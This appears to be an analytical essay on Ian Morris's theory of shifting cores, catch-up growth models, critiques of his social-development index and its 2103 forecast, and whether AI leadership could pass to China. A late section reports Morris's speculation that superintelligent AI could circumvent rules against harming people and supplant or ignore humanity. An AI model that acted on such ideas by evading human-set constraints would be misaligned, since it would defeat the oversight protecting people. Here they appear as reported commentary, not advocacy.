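# Ian Morris's shifting cores and whether AI leadership can move to China

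## How latecomers overtake leaders: from Gerschenkron to Morris, 1952–2010

*Why the West Rules—For Now* is a 2010 book by Ian Morris, a British historian and archaeologist at Stanford University. Morris draws on about 15,000 years of history to ask why a few countries in Europe and North America came to hold most of the world's wealth and weapons over the last two centuries, and whether they will keep them. He argues that centres of wealth and power have always moved. People on the edge of a rich region copy what they find there and improve on it, and in time their own region becomes the centre. Morris therefore disagrees both with historians who trace Western power to an advantage fixed in the distant past and with those who trace it to recent accidents.

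If latecomers regularly overtake leaders, China may overtake the United States in artificial intelligence, where American companies lead and Chinese companies follow. Whether to expect this depends largely on how overtaking works. Morris describes two separate mechanisms, one of which he took from the economist Alexander Gerschenkron.

### Cores and peripheries

Morris (2010), in an excerpt from *Why the West Rules — For Now*, uses "West" and "East" as "geographical labels, not value judgments". The West consists of all the societies that descend from the first farmers at the western end of Eurasia, who domesticated plants and animals around 9500 BC in the hills of what are now Turkey, Iraq and their neighbours. The East consists of those that descend from China's first farmers, who began about 2,000 years later. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz, reviewing the book in *How Big Should Historians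 Think?* (2011), notes that these definitions oddly place the Middle East in the West for almost the whole story and leave most of the world in neither category.

Each side has a core, the region with the highest social development at a given time. Social development is Morris's term for a society's ability to get things done in its physical, economic, social and intellectual environment, and the book scores it on a numerical index. A periphery is a less developed region in contact with a core that can copy from it. The Western core has moved from the hills down to Mesopotamia and Egypt, then to the Mediterranean, north-western Europe and finally North America.

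### Gerschenkron on borrowing and its substitutes

Gerschenkron first made his argument in a conference paper, written in 1951 and published in 1952, which became the opening chapter of *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He was responding to Marx's remark that an advanced industrial country shows a less developed one the picture of its own future. Gerschenkron (1962) called this a half-truth. He accepted that Germany had broadly followed England's road, but argued that a backward country, because it is backward, may industrialize at a different speed and in a different way.

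Latecomers can industrialize quickly because they can borrow machines and methods that other countries have already invented and debugged. The longer a country has waited, the more it can borrow, and the more it can gain in one burst once it starts.

Latecomers could also borrow larger-scale technology than the pioneer had started with. British ironmasters and mill owners started small because the technology of their time was small-scale. By the time Germany and Russia built steelworks, the best techniques were used in very large plants, and a latecomer could build at that size straight away. Gerschenkron thought labour-saving machinery was worth its price even in poor countries with cheap labour, because workers used to factory discipline were scarce there.

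Large plants need a great deal of capital at once, which puts latecomers at a disadvantage. British manufacturers could draw on wealth from earlier trade and farming and on their own reinvested profits. Gerschenkron argued that countries without such wealth, which economists had tended to treat as a precondition of industry, found substitutes for it. In Germany, big banks gathered savings, lent them to industry for long periods and had a say in how firms used them. In Russia in the 1890s, capital was too scarce and commercial trust too low for banks to play this role, so the state taxed the population and paid for railways and factories itself. In *Review of Gerschenkron 1962* (2003), the economic historian Albert Fishlow calls this substitution for supposed prerequisites the central idea of Gerschenkron's work.

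All of this explains why a latecomer can grow faster than the leader ever did, but not why it would end up ahead. The extra speed depends on the backlog, which shrinks as the latecomer borrows from it and is gone once the latecomer has caught up. Even in Gerschenkron's own cases, fast growth did not reliably lead to overtaking. Russian industry grew very quickly in the 1890s, but in 1913 Russia was still one of the poorest countries in Europe. Thorstein Veblen, in a 1915 book on imperial Germany, had come a little closer to a theory of overtaking by adding that Britain suffered a penalty for having gone first.

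### Morris's two mechanisms

Morris borrows the phrase "the advantages of backwardness" from Gerschenkron and applies it more broadly. In Pomeranz's summary of Morris, people next to a core imitate its advances and often surpass it, a process this report calls copying and improving. They may still have soils or forests that the core has used up. They can also see how a technology or an institution has worked elsewhere and correct its faults as they adopt it. Once they are stronger, they challenge the core for political supremacy, and the core has to keep developing or decline.

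The other mechanism concerns location and has no counterpart in Gerschenkron. Morris argues that geography shapes how societies develop, but that development also changes what geography means. A river is of limited use to people who cannot irrigate, and an ocean is a barrier to people without ships that can cross it. Once people have these techniques, a place that was poor because of its location can become the best place to be. According to History News Network's short summary, *Ian Morris's Big Idea*, great rivers came to matter most around 4000 BC, the Mediterranean around 500 BC, the Atlantic around AD 1500 and the Pacific in the twentieth century.

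Morris's historical cases mix the two mechanisms, so it helps to ask of each one which mechanism did the work.

Mesopotamia is the earliest case. In a Carnegie Council talk, *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), Morris describes how farming spread from the hills across Europe within a few thousand years but took a very long time to reach the plains of Iraq, where there is too little rain for crops. The people of the plains needed some 2,000 years, until about 5000 BC, to master irrigation. After that their fields yielded more than those of the hills, and Mesopotamia and Egypt displaced the older core. The people of the plains had copied the hill farmers' crops and animals and improved on them with irrigation. But irrigation raised yields so much because of the rivers, which had been there all along and could not be copied by the hill farmers in return.

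In *Prospect* magazine, Morris tells a similar story about southern China. The rulers of the Han dynasty (206 BC to AD 220) saw the wet valleys beyond the Yangzi as backward country. By about AD 400, migrants from the north had learned to build highly productive rice paddies there, and the south later fed the East as it overtook the West.

Atlantic Europe is central to the book's main question. Chinese inventors developed ocean-going ships and working guns between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, and both spread west. The oldest known gun, found in Manchuria, dates from 1288, and a manuscript from 1328, now in Oxford, shows a much better one. Europeans had copied and improved a weapon from the other end of Eurasia remarkably quickly. This didn't put Europe ahead, since the Chinese had guns and ships too. In the early fifteenth century, Chinese fleets in the Indian Ocean were far larger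 than any in Europe, and the first great expedition carried about 28,000 sailors.

Morris argues that distance gave Europe the advantage. Along the winds a sailing ship has to use, the voyage to the Americas is about 3,000 miles from north-western Europe and about 6,000 from China. This difference didn't matter until ships could cross oceans. Once they could, the shorter voyage let Europeans reach the Americas first and build an Atlantic trading economy. The rest of his explanation has more steps and is more open to dispute. He argues that ocean trade made Europeans ask practical questions about winds, tides and astronomy, which fed a scientific revolution, and that the new wealth pushed up British wages, which gave British manufacturers a reason to mechanize and burn coal. Morris thinks East Asians would eventually have colonized the New World themselves if they had had more time.

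Then the United States passed Britain. Steamships and railways connected the North American interior to the world market, and Americans adapted British industrial methods to a large country. Morris says they did this far more successfully than the British were managing at home. Both mechanisms contributed. In the talk, Morris says the American economy was about half the size of the British in 1842 and twice its size in 1904, "if I've got the dates right."

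The numbers fit fairly well with Angus Maddison's estimates of past GDP, a common starting point for economic historians. He put American output at about a third of British output in 1820, two-thirds in 1850, near equality in 1870 and 2.3 times as much in 1913, which implies a little over half in 1842 and a little under double in 1904. But these are totals, and the American population more than quadrupled between 1840 and 1900. On Maddison's figures, American output per head was still slightly below Britain's in 1900 and moved ahead only in the years before the First World War. Much of what Morris calls a remarkable transformation therefore came from population growth.

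The sequence ends in East Asia. The American-centred economy of the twentieth century drew in Japan, then South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, and then China, and turned them from peripheries into new cores. In *Prospect* Morris calls this rise "entirely predictable".

### Can copying alone produce overtaking?

A simple piece of economics makes it possible to check how much of this copying can explain. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled the speed at which an economy puts known techniques into practice. (Their evidence came from American agriculture, where better educated farmers took up profitable innovations sooner.) Let T be the best level of technology known and A the level in use. Then

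dA/dt = φ(T − A)

so the level in use rises each year by a fraction φ of the remaining gap, and φ is larger where people have more education. T grows at a constant rate g, whatever happens to A. Later economists read T as the leading country and A as a follower. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, describe the model, read this way, as a formal version of Gerschenkron's catch-up hypothesis.

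The follower grows fast when it is far behind and slows down as it approaches. In the long run it settles at a fixed ratio to the leader,

T/A = 1 + g/φ

which is above 1 whenever the leader is still advancing. Suppose the leader improves by 10% a year and the follower closes gaps at 20% a year. Then T/A = 1.5, and the follower settles at two-thirds of the leader's level. It is easy to see why it stays there: the gap is a third of T, a fifth of that gap is a fifteenth of T, and a fifteenth of T is exactly 10% of the follower's own level. So the follower now grows at 10% as well, and the ratio stops changing. It has the technology that the leader had about four years earlier (ln 1.5 divided by 0.10).

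A follower of this kind never passes the leader, because if A came close to T, the right-hand side of the equation would shrink towards zero while T kept rising.

The model has another property that is easy to overlook. Keep φ at 20% and vary the leader's speed:

| Leader's growth per year | Follower's level, as a share of the leader's | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 67% | 4.1 |
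| 20% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 40% | 33% | 2.7 |

When the leader speeds up, the follower's delay gets shorter, but its capability falls relative to the leader's. Observers can therefore correctly report that the follower is catching up or falling behind, depending on whether they measure the gap in time or in capability.

For overtaking, something has to be added to copying. Benhabib and Spiegel give each country its own rate of innovation on top of what it borrows, and then the country with the highest rate of its own ends up in front, wherever it started. Take the follower at two-thirds of the leader's level again. If its own innovation adds 5% a year against the leader's 10%, it climbs to 80% and stops. If it adds 12%, it draws level in about eight years. Without any copying, the same two-point advantage would have needed about twenty. (The rates here are invented for illustration.)

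Morris's argument therefore depends on latecomers improving what they copy. Copying saves a latecomer a great deal of time and brings it close enough to the leader for a small advantage in innovation to be decisive, but it doesn't provide that advantage. Changed geography is one possible source. The farmers of Mesopotamia had rivers that the hill farmers couldn't imitate, and the Europeans had a short crossing to the Americas that the Chinese couldn't. A latecomer could also gain the advantage if the leader slowed down, which is roughly what Veblen had in mind. If the latecomer has no such advantage and the leader keeps its pace, the advantages of backwardness only bring the latecomer to a close second place.

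### Why East Asia rose and other peripheries did not

Most peripheries have also not come close to overtaking the core, which is awkward for Morris's argument. Before the nineteenth century, societies in the East mainly copied each other, as did those in the West. Once Western power reached everywhere, the rest of the world became a periphery of the Western core, so by Morris's reasoning challengers should have appeared in many places. Pomeranz points out that the technologies East Asians adopted were also open, at least in theory, to people in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia. None of these regions mounted a comparable challenge to the West.

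Morris also sees the problem, and answers it with two conditions. Regions did better in the twentieth century if they already had high social development before Europeans arrived, and if Europeans never fully colonized them. When asked at the Carnegie Council to compare China with India, Morris said that China and Japan met both conditions and moved fastest. He said India was highly developed but came under British rule and has moved more slowly, while sub-Saharan Africa had neither advantage and has moved slowest.

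The pattern roughly holds, but Pomeranz finds it hard to say what it explains. Escape from colonization may simply be a result of earlier development rather than a separate condition, since strong states were difficult to conquer and Europeans had less need to conquer places where trade already ran smoothly. The level of earlier development is also uncertain, because Morris gives no scores for regions outside East and West, and parts of Latin America might not fit the ranking.

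It is also unclear why colonial rule should have held a region back. The indemnities China paid for its lost wars were larger than what most colonies sent to their rulers, and Western powers forced free trade on China as they did on colonies. Elsewhere in the book, Morris treats conquest as a brutal but effective way for development to spread. If peripheries gain by adopting a core's institutions, direct rule by the core might even have sped up their development. Perhaps institutions take root better when local people choose and adapt them, which would fit Gerschenkron's stress on substitutes, but Morris doesn't make that argument.

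The four smaller Asian economies in Morris's sequence pose a separate problem for his condition, which concerns European rule. Taiwan and Korea meet it only technically, because their colonial ruler was Japan. Hong Kong and Singapore fail it because they were British colonies.

Schooling may be part of what is missing. Benhabib and Spiegel also tried a version of the model in which techniques are harder to borrow the further behind a country is. In that version, a follower with too little education falls further behind every year. It was the better fit to data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 on total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. The estimated threshold in 1960 was an average of 1.78 years of schooling. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 then lost ground to the United States. They estimated the threshold from the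 same data, so this is a good fit more than a successful forecast. Still, it suggests that earlier development may matter by leaving people better able to use the techniques they borrow. It also suggests that independence isn't enough, since Nepal, which no European power ever colonized, was one of only four countries still below the threshold in 1995.

Even within East Asia, Morris's two conditions leave a large difference unexplained. China and Japan both met them, yet Japan was an industrial power by the early twentieth century and China's rapid growth began only around 1980. That gap of most of a century is small on a scale of 15,000 years, and in the Carnegie Council talk Morris counts it among the "relatively small differences between countries", where leaders' decisions often have a big impact.

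## The social-development index and historians' objections, 2010–2013

Morris's social-development index gives the Eastern and Western cores one score each at intervals from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. He uses it to compare societies as different as imperial Rome and Song China, and to say whether and when one core overtook the other. He put the evidence and calculations online in October 2010, in a technical appendix of more than 200 pages. Princeton University Press published a more developed version in 2013 as *The Measure of Civilization*.

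### How Morris scores East and West

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, based his method on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which judges countries by a few measurable traits. He uses four: energy capture (all the energy a society uses per person per day, including food, fuel and raw materials), the size of the largest city (as a proxy for organization), information technology and war-making capacity. Morris (2013), in *The Measure of Civilization*, a Carnegie Council talk about the book, conceded that ancient Rome was "an absolute dysfunctional nightmare", but argued that no earlier society could have organized even a dysfunctional city of a million people.

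On each trait, the region that did best in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other score is proportional to that. The traits have equal weight because Morris saw no reason to favour any of them.

In 2000, for example, people in the United States used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day. This earns 250 points for energy capture, so one point equals 920 kilocalories. For 1800, Morris estimates 38,000 kilocalories in Britain and 36,000 in the Yangzi delta, which gives the West 41.3 points and the East 39.1. The difference of 2,000 kilocalories is about what one adult needs to eat in a day, and it is small compared with the uncertainties. Morris attributes about 25,000 of the Western kilocalories to firewood and other plant matter, and the peasants who relied on these most left few records.

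The other traits need more judgement. In *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of the 2013 book, Currie (2014) notes that Morris considered army sizes, weapons and effectiveness in battle when he scored war-making, but did not calculate the scores directly from such figures.

These are the scores for the last three dates, rounded from Morris's appendix. (Its energy scores for 1800 are about a tenth of a point higher than the division gives.)

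| Trait | West 1800 | East 1800 | West 1900 | East 1900 | West 2000 | East 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy capture | 41.4 | 39.2 | 100.3 | 53.4 | 250.0 | 113.3 |
| Largest city | 8.4 | 10.3 | 61.8 | 16.4 | 156.4 | 250.0 |
| War-making | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 250.0 | 12.5 |
| Information technology | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 250.0 | 189.0 |
| Total | 50.6 | 49.8 | 170.2 | 71.1 | 906.4 | 564.8 |

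The Eastern energy scores for 1900 and 2000 are Japan's, and the Eastern city in both years is Tokyo. The Western cities are London in 1900 and New York in 2000.

The West scores higher until AD 541, the East from then until 1773, and the West again since. Morris uses this pattern against both camps he disagrees with. The East's 1,200-year lead counts against the view that the West has had a fixed advantage since ancient times, and the West's lead for about 90% of the time since the Ice Age counts against the view that its success is a recent accident.

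### What do the scores measure?

The index gives the traits equal points in 2000, but their influence is unequal in earlier periods. Weapons and communications improved so much in the twentieth century that their earlier scores are close to zero, while Western energy use per person has grown only about sixfold since 1800. Pomeranz points out that energy capture therefore makes up 75 to 90% of the total at most dates before the industrial revolution. The energy gap of 1800 is worth more than four times the points the West gained in war-making between 3000 BC, before chariots or iron weapons, and the age of Napoleon.

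Energy use is only a loose guide to what a society can do. In 2008 Canadians used twice as much energy per head as the Japanese, and North Koreans almost twice as much as Filipinos. Climate, diet and heavy industry can produce differences that large, whereas Morris's East and West were only 6% apart in 1800.

Morris had anticipated part of this objection. He shows that an index of energy capture alone would have much the same shape, with the West ahead 90% of the time and the East ahead between about 550 and 1750. He kept the other traits because they have grown much faster than energy use since the industrial revolution, so energy alone would understate the change. His reply is fair about the index's broad shape, and it also confirms that the other three traits hardly affect the result before 1800.

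Currie's review offers better support. He too finds that energy usually contributes 75% or more of the total score, and he would have preferred a scale without this bias. But he reports that Morris gets basically the same pattern by adding the logarithms of the scores, which gives energy less weight. Currie also looks at city size alone, which he considers the most objective of the four measures. The West starts ahead, the East narrows the gap around 1100 BC, and Rome restores the Western lead. China then has the largest cities from about 600 to 1800, before London takes over. City size is a small part of the early totals, so this agreement is some evidence for the index. In 2000, however, city size and the full index disagree, because Tokyo was larger than New York.

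Currie is less happy with how Morris set the war-making scores. Morris compared armies across the two regions as he scored them, marking sixteenth-century Ming China down against the Habsburg and Ottoman empires, for example. He therefore built part of the answer to which region was ahead into the scores before adding them up.

Pomeranz also objects to the name "social development". He argues that a society can have a large effect on its surroundings without controlling them, since "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control". He would call what the index measures "power". Morris insists that a high score is not a sign of moral worth, but Pomeranz thinks the word still matters because destroying a less developed society can sound like progress in a way that destroying a weaker one does not.

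The scores for 2000 make this objection stronger than Pomeranz claimed. The West leads by 342 points, 238 of them from war-making. Without that trait, the West would lead 656 to 552.

Morris replies that critics who would rather measure something else should name it and show that it gives more useful results. Pomeranz finds it hard to think of four better measures for which evidence exists. He would build separate indices for shorter periods, each using traits that varied meaningfully at the time.

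The harshest reviews were about culture. According to Pomeranz, historians including Ricardo Duchesne (2011) and Peer Vries (2012) attacked Morris from very different perspectives, but objected most to how little importance he gives to culture, individuals and accident. Morris leaves culture out of the index because a trait has to mean the same thing in every society, and judgements about art or literature do not. He also gives ideas little independent weight as causes because he thinks each society tends to get the thought it needs. Pomeranz wouldn't go that far, but he defends trying to see how much material causes can explain before bringing in culture.

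This dispute is more about how to explain the scores than about the scores themselves. Morris could have measured the industrial revolution correctly and still be wrong about why it happened in Britain. Currie makes the related point that a single number for each date can show when development took off, but not which of the competing explanations is right.

### The hard ceiling

Morris also uses the scores to argue that societies reach a hard ceiling, a level of development where they must either break through by innovating or fall back. Rome scored 43 points in the first century AD, but by 700 the Western score had dropped to 28. Song China reached about 42 points in the eleventh century, and the East later fell back too. Neither region got clearly beyond this level until the eighteenth century, when Britain began to turn coal into mechanical power.

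Morris argues that growth causes problems because larger and better connected societies are harder to run, use up their resources, spread epidemics along their trade routes and pass on their skills to rivals at their edges.

Pomeranz accepts that there was a material limit, since it is hard to imagine a city of five million people without mechanized transport or structural steel. But he doubts that a society that reaches such a limit has to collapse. Morris has only two cases, and a hard ceiling seems recognizable only in hindsight, from the point where decline set in. Perhaps Rome and the Song could have stayed near the limit for much longer with better leaders or better luck. The West also stagnated and then declined after about 1300 BC, at only 24 points, and Pomeranz sees no comparable energy limit there. He calls the hard ceiling plausible, but "a long way from being demonstrated".

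Morris's figures also fit poorly with his "hard ceiling" on preindustrial development. Morris scores the East at 49.8 in 1800, about 15% above Rome's peak, although China had not industrialized. Either the ceiling was less firm than the term suggests, or the scores are too rough to show where it was.

### How wrong could the scores be?

Morris accepts that his scores contain errors. He calls index-building "chainsaw art" and says the useful question is whether the errors are large enough to distort the shape of history. He tested this by raising every Western score by 10% and lowering every Eastern score by 10%, then doing the reverse. In both tests the West still led for most of the period and the East for several centuries, but adjusting the scores in the East's favour cut the West's share of time in the lead from 92.5% to 56%.

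With errors of 20%, the pattern disappears. The West always leads in one version, and the East leads 90% of the time in the other. Morris answers that errors this large would have absurd consequences. If he had underrated the West and overrated the East by 20%, Rome under Augustus would have been only five points behind industrial Japan in 1900. (In the 2013 talk he put Rome ahead of Japan, but his scores give Rome 52 and Japan 57.) He concludes that the margin of error is certainly below 20% and probably below 10%.

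This is a good defence of the long trend, because no believable correction would remove the rise since the Ice Age or the leap after 1800. It is a much weaker defence of close comparisons. The totals for 1800 are less than 2% apart, so with an error of 10% we can't tell which region was ahead.

The date when the West last overtook the East is just as uncertain. Morris puts it at 1773. But the West was already ahead in 1400 in the version of his test that favours it by 10%, and the East still led in 1800, by 55 points to 46, in the version that favours the East. Morris finds both versions hard to believe, but he accepts that the margin of error may be that large, in which case the possible dates span at least four centuries.

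His test also assumes that every score for a region is wrong by the same percentage. Errors that vary by date would change the growth rates as well as the levels, and forecasts depend on growth rates.

### The forecast for 2103

In the 2013 talk, Morris extended the twentieth-century trends and found that the East would catch up with the West in 2103, at roughly 5,000 points. He said the date shows only what happens if the growth rates hold.

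Morris described the projection as linear, but straight lines through these scores never cross after 2000. The West gained 736 points in the twentieth century and the East 494. If each gained as many points again, the Western lead would grow from 342 points to 584. A score near 5,000 requires constant percentage growth. Morris may have meant that, since such growth looks like a straight line on the logarithmic graphs he often uses.

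With constant percentage growth, the number of years from 2000 to the crossing is the logarithm of the West's lead in 2000 divided by the yearly rate at which the East is closing it:

t = 100 × ln(906.37/564.83) / [ln(564.83/71.09) − ln(906.37/170.24)]

= 100 × 0.473 / (2.073 − 1.672) ≈ 118

On Morris's published scores, the East would overtake the West in 2118, at about 6,500 points. In 2103 the West would still lead by roughly 5,070 to 4,780. Lowering the Eastern score for 1900 only slightly, from Morris's 71 to 67, would move the crossing to 2103.

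The East grew by 2.09% a year and the West by 1.69%. The date depends on that difference of 0.4 percentage points, so small changes move it a long way. The dates below are calculated from Morris's scores, with one change at a time, and are not his own forecasts.

| Change | East passes West |
|---|---|
| None | 2118 |
| Eastern growth of 2.0% a year | 2154 |
| Eastern growth of 1.9% a year | 2225 |
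| Eastern growth of 1.8% a year | 2423 |
| Eastern growth of 1.69% a year, the same as Western | never |
| All Eastern scores 10% higher, all Western scores 10% lower | 2068 |
| All Eastern scores 10% lower, all Western scores 10% higher | 2168 |
| War-making left out | 2025 |
| Each trait extended separately, then added | 2036 |

The last two rows are perhaps the most troubling, because they do not depend on any error in the scores. Extending each trait separately is as reasonable as extending the total, but it brings the crossing forward by about eighty years. This is mainly because the East's information technology score rose from 0.3 points to 189, and another 630-fold increase would far outweigh the other traits.

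Errors that differ between dates could even remove the crossing. Suppose that Morris scored the East 10% too low in 1900 and 10% too high in 2000, and made the opposite mistakes for the West. The West would then have been 1.96 times as developed as the East in both years, and the East would not have caught up during the century. This combination of errors is unlikely, especially as the energy and city figures for 2000 are good, but none of the errors is larger than the 10% that Morris says his argument can survive. His defence of the long trend therefore does very little to support the forecast.

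Pomeranz reads the book as predicting that the East will surpass the West earlier, around the middle of this century, thanks to the advantages of backwardness. He adds that projections of GDP and other indicators suggest the same. Morris gave later dates in his talks. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one talk (2011), the East will retake the lead by the end of the century if present trends continue. In 2013 Morris expected the United States to stay at the centre for another generation, perhaps two, but probably not three.

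The mid-century date may therefore be based on measures other than the index. For the totals to cross in 2050, Eastern growth would have to average 2.65% a year while Western growth stayed the same. Morris thinks constant rates are a conservative assumption, because development seemed to be speeding up after 2000. But faster growth would make the totals cross earlier only if the East's growth rate rose by more percentage points than the West's.

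Even a reliable date for the East would not apply to China, because Japan supplies the East's scores for energy capture and city size, which make up 363 of its 565 points in 2000. Nearly half of the East's gain over the twentieth century came from Tokyo's growth from 1.75 million people to 26.7 million. If Tokyo kept growing at that rate, it would have about 400 million residents by 2100. A projection for China would have to start from China's own energy use and the size of its largest city, which were both well below Japan's in 2000, and use growth rates that have since been much higher.

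## What Morris says about AI, 2010 to the present

In *Why the West Rules—For Now*, Morris projects that the East will overtake the West in 2103, but he argues that by then machine intelligence or a global disaster may have changed the world so much that it no longer matters who is ahead.

Morris returned to this idea in a 2014 book on war and in two long interviews with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The first interview is Wiblin and Harris's *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (July 2022). The second, published in 2023 when ChatGPT was still new, is Morris's last known statement on AI.

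### Singularity or Nightfall

In his 2010 talk, Morris said that reaching the forecast's 5,000 points would mean four times as much change in one century as in the previous 15,000 years. In 2022 he said nine times, but his own figures give a little over four. That score implies cities of 140 million people and weapons that would make nuclear bombs look as outdated as muskets.

For information technology, Morris relies on the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicts a "singularity", a point at which technology improves so fast that change seems instantaneous and people merge with their machines. In his 2010 book, Morris imagines people connecting their brains to a giant computer, or even moving into it.

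Growth can also fail. Morris finds the same five problems in all the great collapses: mass migration, state failure, famine, epidemics and climate change. All five threaten the world today, and nuclear weapons would make a collapse far worse now. He calls this outcome Nightfall, after an Isaac Asimov story about a planet whose people regularly destroy their own civilization. Morris is fairly optimistic that people can avoid it, because they know much more than the Romans or the Song Chinese did about why societies collapse.

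He rules out anything in between. In 2023 Wiblin put to him the argument that innovation could stagnate because new ideas are getting harder to find and there may soon be fewer people to look for them. Morris replied that computers already multiply what a smaller population can do. He added that a world which stopped innovating would not stay as it is, because it would still be burning fossil fuels and holding nuclear weapons. It would need new technology to avoid disaster, and that technology would transform everything else.

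The last step is the weakest, because a world that replaced coal and oil with solar power would have changed a great deal, but its people would still be recognizably human. Pomeranz expects something between Singularity and Nightfall, and criticizes Morris for dismissing energy conservation, which could at least give people more time.

### What would happen to the shifting cores

Morris's explanation of why cores move requires separate regions, some of them better placed than others. He thinks the singularity would remove both conditions. In the 2010 talk he said that change on this scale could make geography "basically meaningless". In 2022 he pointed out that he and Wiblin were talking face to face from 6,000 miles apart. He added that if human minds eventually merged into one, it would make no sense to ask whether the East or the West was ahead.

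Nightfall would end the pattern for a different reason. Past collapses were regional, so other places could carry on. The fall of Rome did little harm to most of the world, and North America came through the Second World War undamaged and helped the rest recover. Morris argues that the world is now running a single global experiment, and that if it fails, no periphery will be left unharmed to become the next core.

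In Morris's account, sufficiently advanced AI would end the series of technologies, including irrigation, ocean-going ships and steam engines, that moved the core from one place to another. Using his history to predict that China will overtake the United States in AI instead treats AI as the latest technology in that series.

In 2023 Morris expected the transformation to take "a couple of generations", and his argument does not rule out the core moving again before it is complete. On his account, China could therefore take the lead in AI in the coming decades, though that lead might not matter for long.

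### Machine intelligence as a successor

Morris's picture of the singularity has changed since 2010. At first he followed Kurzweil in imagining that people would merge with machines, and he still talked this way in 2022. In 2023 he said things did not seem to be going in that direction. He instead expected a separate kind of intelligence, which might have no interest in sharing its existence with people.

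Morris says he had been moving towards this view for a decade. He wrote most of *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) in 2012 and 2013, and says he already sensed then that within a century the intentions of machines would matter more than those of people. In the book he called this "the computerisation of everything". He gave this account after ChatGPT appeared, so he may have been less definite at the time.

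In the 80,000 Hours interview, Morris compares AI to a new species. Developers keep, modify and copy the models that work well, and the models increasingly help to build their successors. He sees this as a form of evolution in which human choices are only one of the pressures. More intelligent human species repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, and Neanderthals probably couldn't understand the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organize against it. He doubts that people today are better placed. He also doubts that built-in rules against harming people would hold, because a mind vastly more powerful than all of humanity could probably find a way around them.

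He is less sure what would happen to people. One of his comparisons, borrowed from his Stanford colleague Matt Lowenstein, is with horses. Their numbers grew enormously after people domesticated them, then fell by more than 90% in the twentieth century once engines could do their work. Competition between species has usually been brutal, and Morris says that on past evidence alone, humanity in its present form may soon be extinct. But he finds it hard to see what machines would fight people for. They don't need food or farmland, and a superintelligence could presumably find new sources of the energy they do need. He guesses that machines might ignore people most of the time.

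A weakness of the comparison with Neanderthals is that people design AI, train it and decide how much of it to make, while Neanderthals did none of this with *Homo sapiens*. Morris's best answer came in 2022, when he discussed a ban on fighter planes that make their own decisions. He argued that such planes would react in nanoseconds and beat planes with human pilots, so countries that obeyed the ban would lose to those that ignored it. Wiblin objected that powerful countries had managed to limit chemical and biological weapons, partly because it suited them to keep such weapons away from weaker rivals.

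Morris's answer also depends on countries competing. If rivalry between states makes AI impossible to stop, then states still matter a great deal while people are building it, and so does which one is ahead. States would stop mattering only once machines acted independently of the countries that built them. Morris gives no technical reason to expect this, and he says he doesn't know enough about AI to write about it in detail. He would like to see a historian work on the subject with someone who does.

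### The "globocop", the United States and China

Even if machines eventually take over, people have to avoid a major war until then. Morris's worry about this period comes from his work on the history of violence.

Morris estimates that about one person in ten died violently in the Stone Age, but only about one in a hundred in the twentieth century, despite two world wars. He gives most of the credit to strong governments. Rulers usually won power by force, but then stopped their subjects from fighting each other so that they would farm and pay taxes.

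Morris thinks a dominant country, which he calls a "globocop", can have a similar effect on other countries. Britain was the globocop from 1815 to 1914, and the United States has been since 1945. Other governments rarely started wars that the globocop opposed, because they expected to lose. When the globocop weakens, or rivals believe it has, some of them begin to think they might gain from using force. Morris believes that German leaders after 1890 and Vladimir Putin before he invaded Ukraine both reasoned this way.

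In 2022 he said that the United States was losing its grip and that other countries could see it, as he had predicted in *War!*. In 2023 he said that "a lot of international relations people" see China's leaders making similar calculations to Germany's. He was reporting other people's view, but he agreed that war between states was becoming more likely. He described a race between the growing danger of such a war and the arrival of a new kind of global enforcer. The enforcer seems to be machine intelligence, since he had just said that machines would not allow wars that were against their interests.

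The evidence for the globocop argument is limited. Morris has only two examples, and in the second, the effect of American power is hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons, which he also credits with preventing wars since 1945.

Morris goes further in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, saying that every major shift of wealth and power has brought massive violence, "without exception". The United States overtook Britain without the two fighting each other, but Morris makes this case fit by treating the years from 1914 to 1989 as one long struggle in which an American world order replaced a British one, with most of the violence directed at others, mainly Germany. Pomeranz notes that optimists about China tend to cite the fairly peaceful handover from Britain to the United States, while pessimists cite Germany's challenge to Britain in the same period. Pomeranz thinks both groups use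 too few examples.

Morris does not think a shift of power has to end in disaster. In 2010 he pointed out that Western Europeans had lost their leading position over the previous century, yet typically lived 30 years longer than before and earned five times as much. He partly blamed the world wars on Europe's panicked reaction to its decline, and found American writing about China uncomfortably similar to what Europeans had once written about America. The worst outcome he imagines in the 2010 book is a war between the United States and China over global leadership, which would probably draw in Russia.

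Morris doesn't apply the globocop argument to competition over AI. If the argument is right, though, a widespread belief that China was about to take the lead could be dangerous even if mistaken, because the argument is about what governments think they can get away with.

Morris made his most direct known comment on AI and China in 2022. He said that many people in China expect authoritarian governments to make the best use of AI and green energy. Nobody yet knows whether they are right, he said, just as nobody three hundred years ago could have known that democracy would suit industrial societies. He thought other countries might start to copy China if it turned out to be more successful, as they copied Britain in the nineteenth century.

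In 2023 he also said that China's growth was slowing as its economy matured, after years of about 10% growth while it adopted its own versions of Western industrial technology. The catch-up model would predict this pattern.

### Will place stop mattering?

Pomeranz disagrees with Morris's claim that the whole world will share the same fate. He thinks Morris overlooks the large part of humanity that lives in neither East nor West. People in Mogadishu may have mobile phones, but nothing suggests that they or their children will benefit fully from a network of human and machine minds. Forecasters expected the world to add two billion or more people over the next 50 years, and most of them would live in or near the tropics, far from both cores.

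A disaster would also harm some places more than others. Rising seas threaten New York and Amsterdam as well as Calcutta and Dhaka, but the richer cities can spend far more on protection.

Pomeranz's best evidence that states still matter is migration. Travel is far cheaper than in 1913, news of opportunities abroad spreads more easily, and there are many more borders to cross. Yet the share of people living outside their country of birth was not dramatically higher when he wrote in 2011. He concludes that governments are still good at keeping people in or out.

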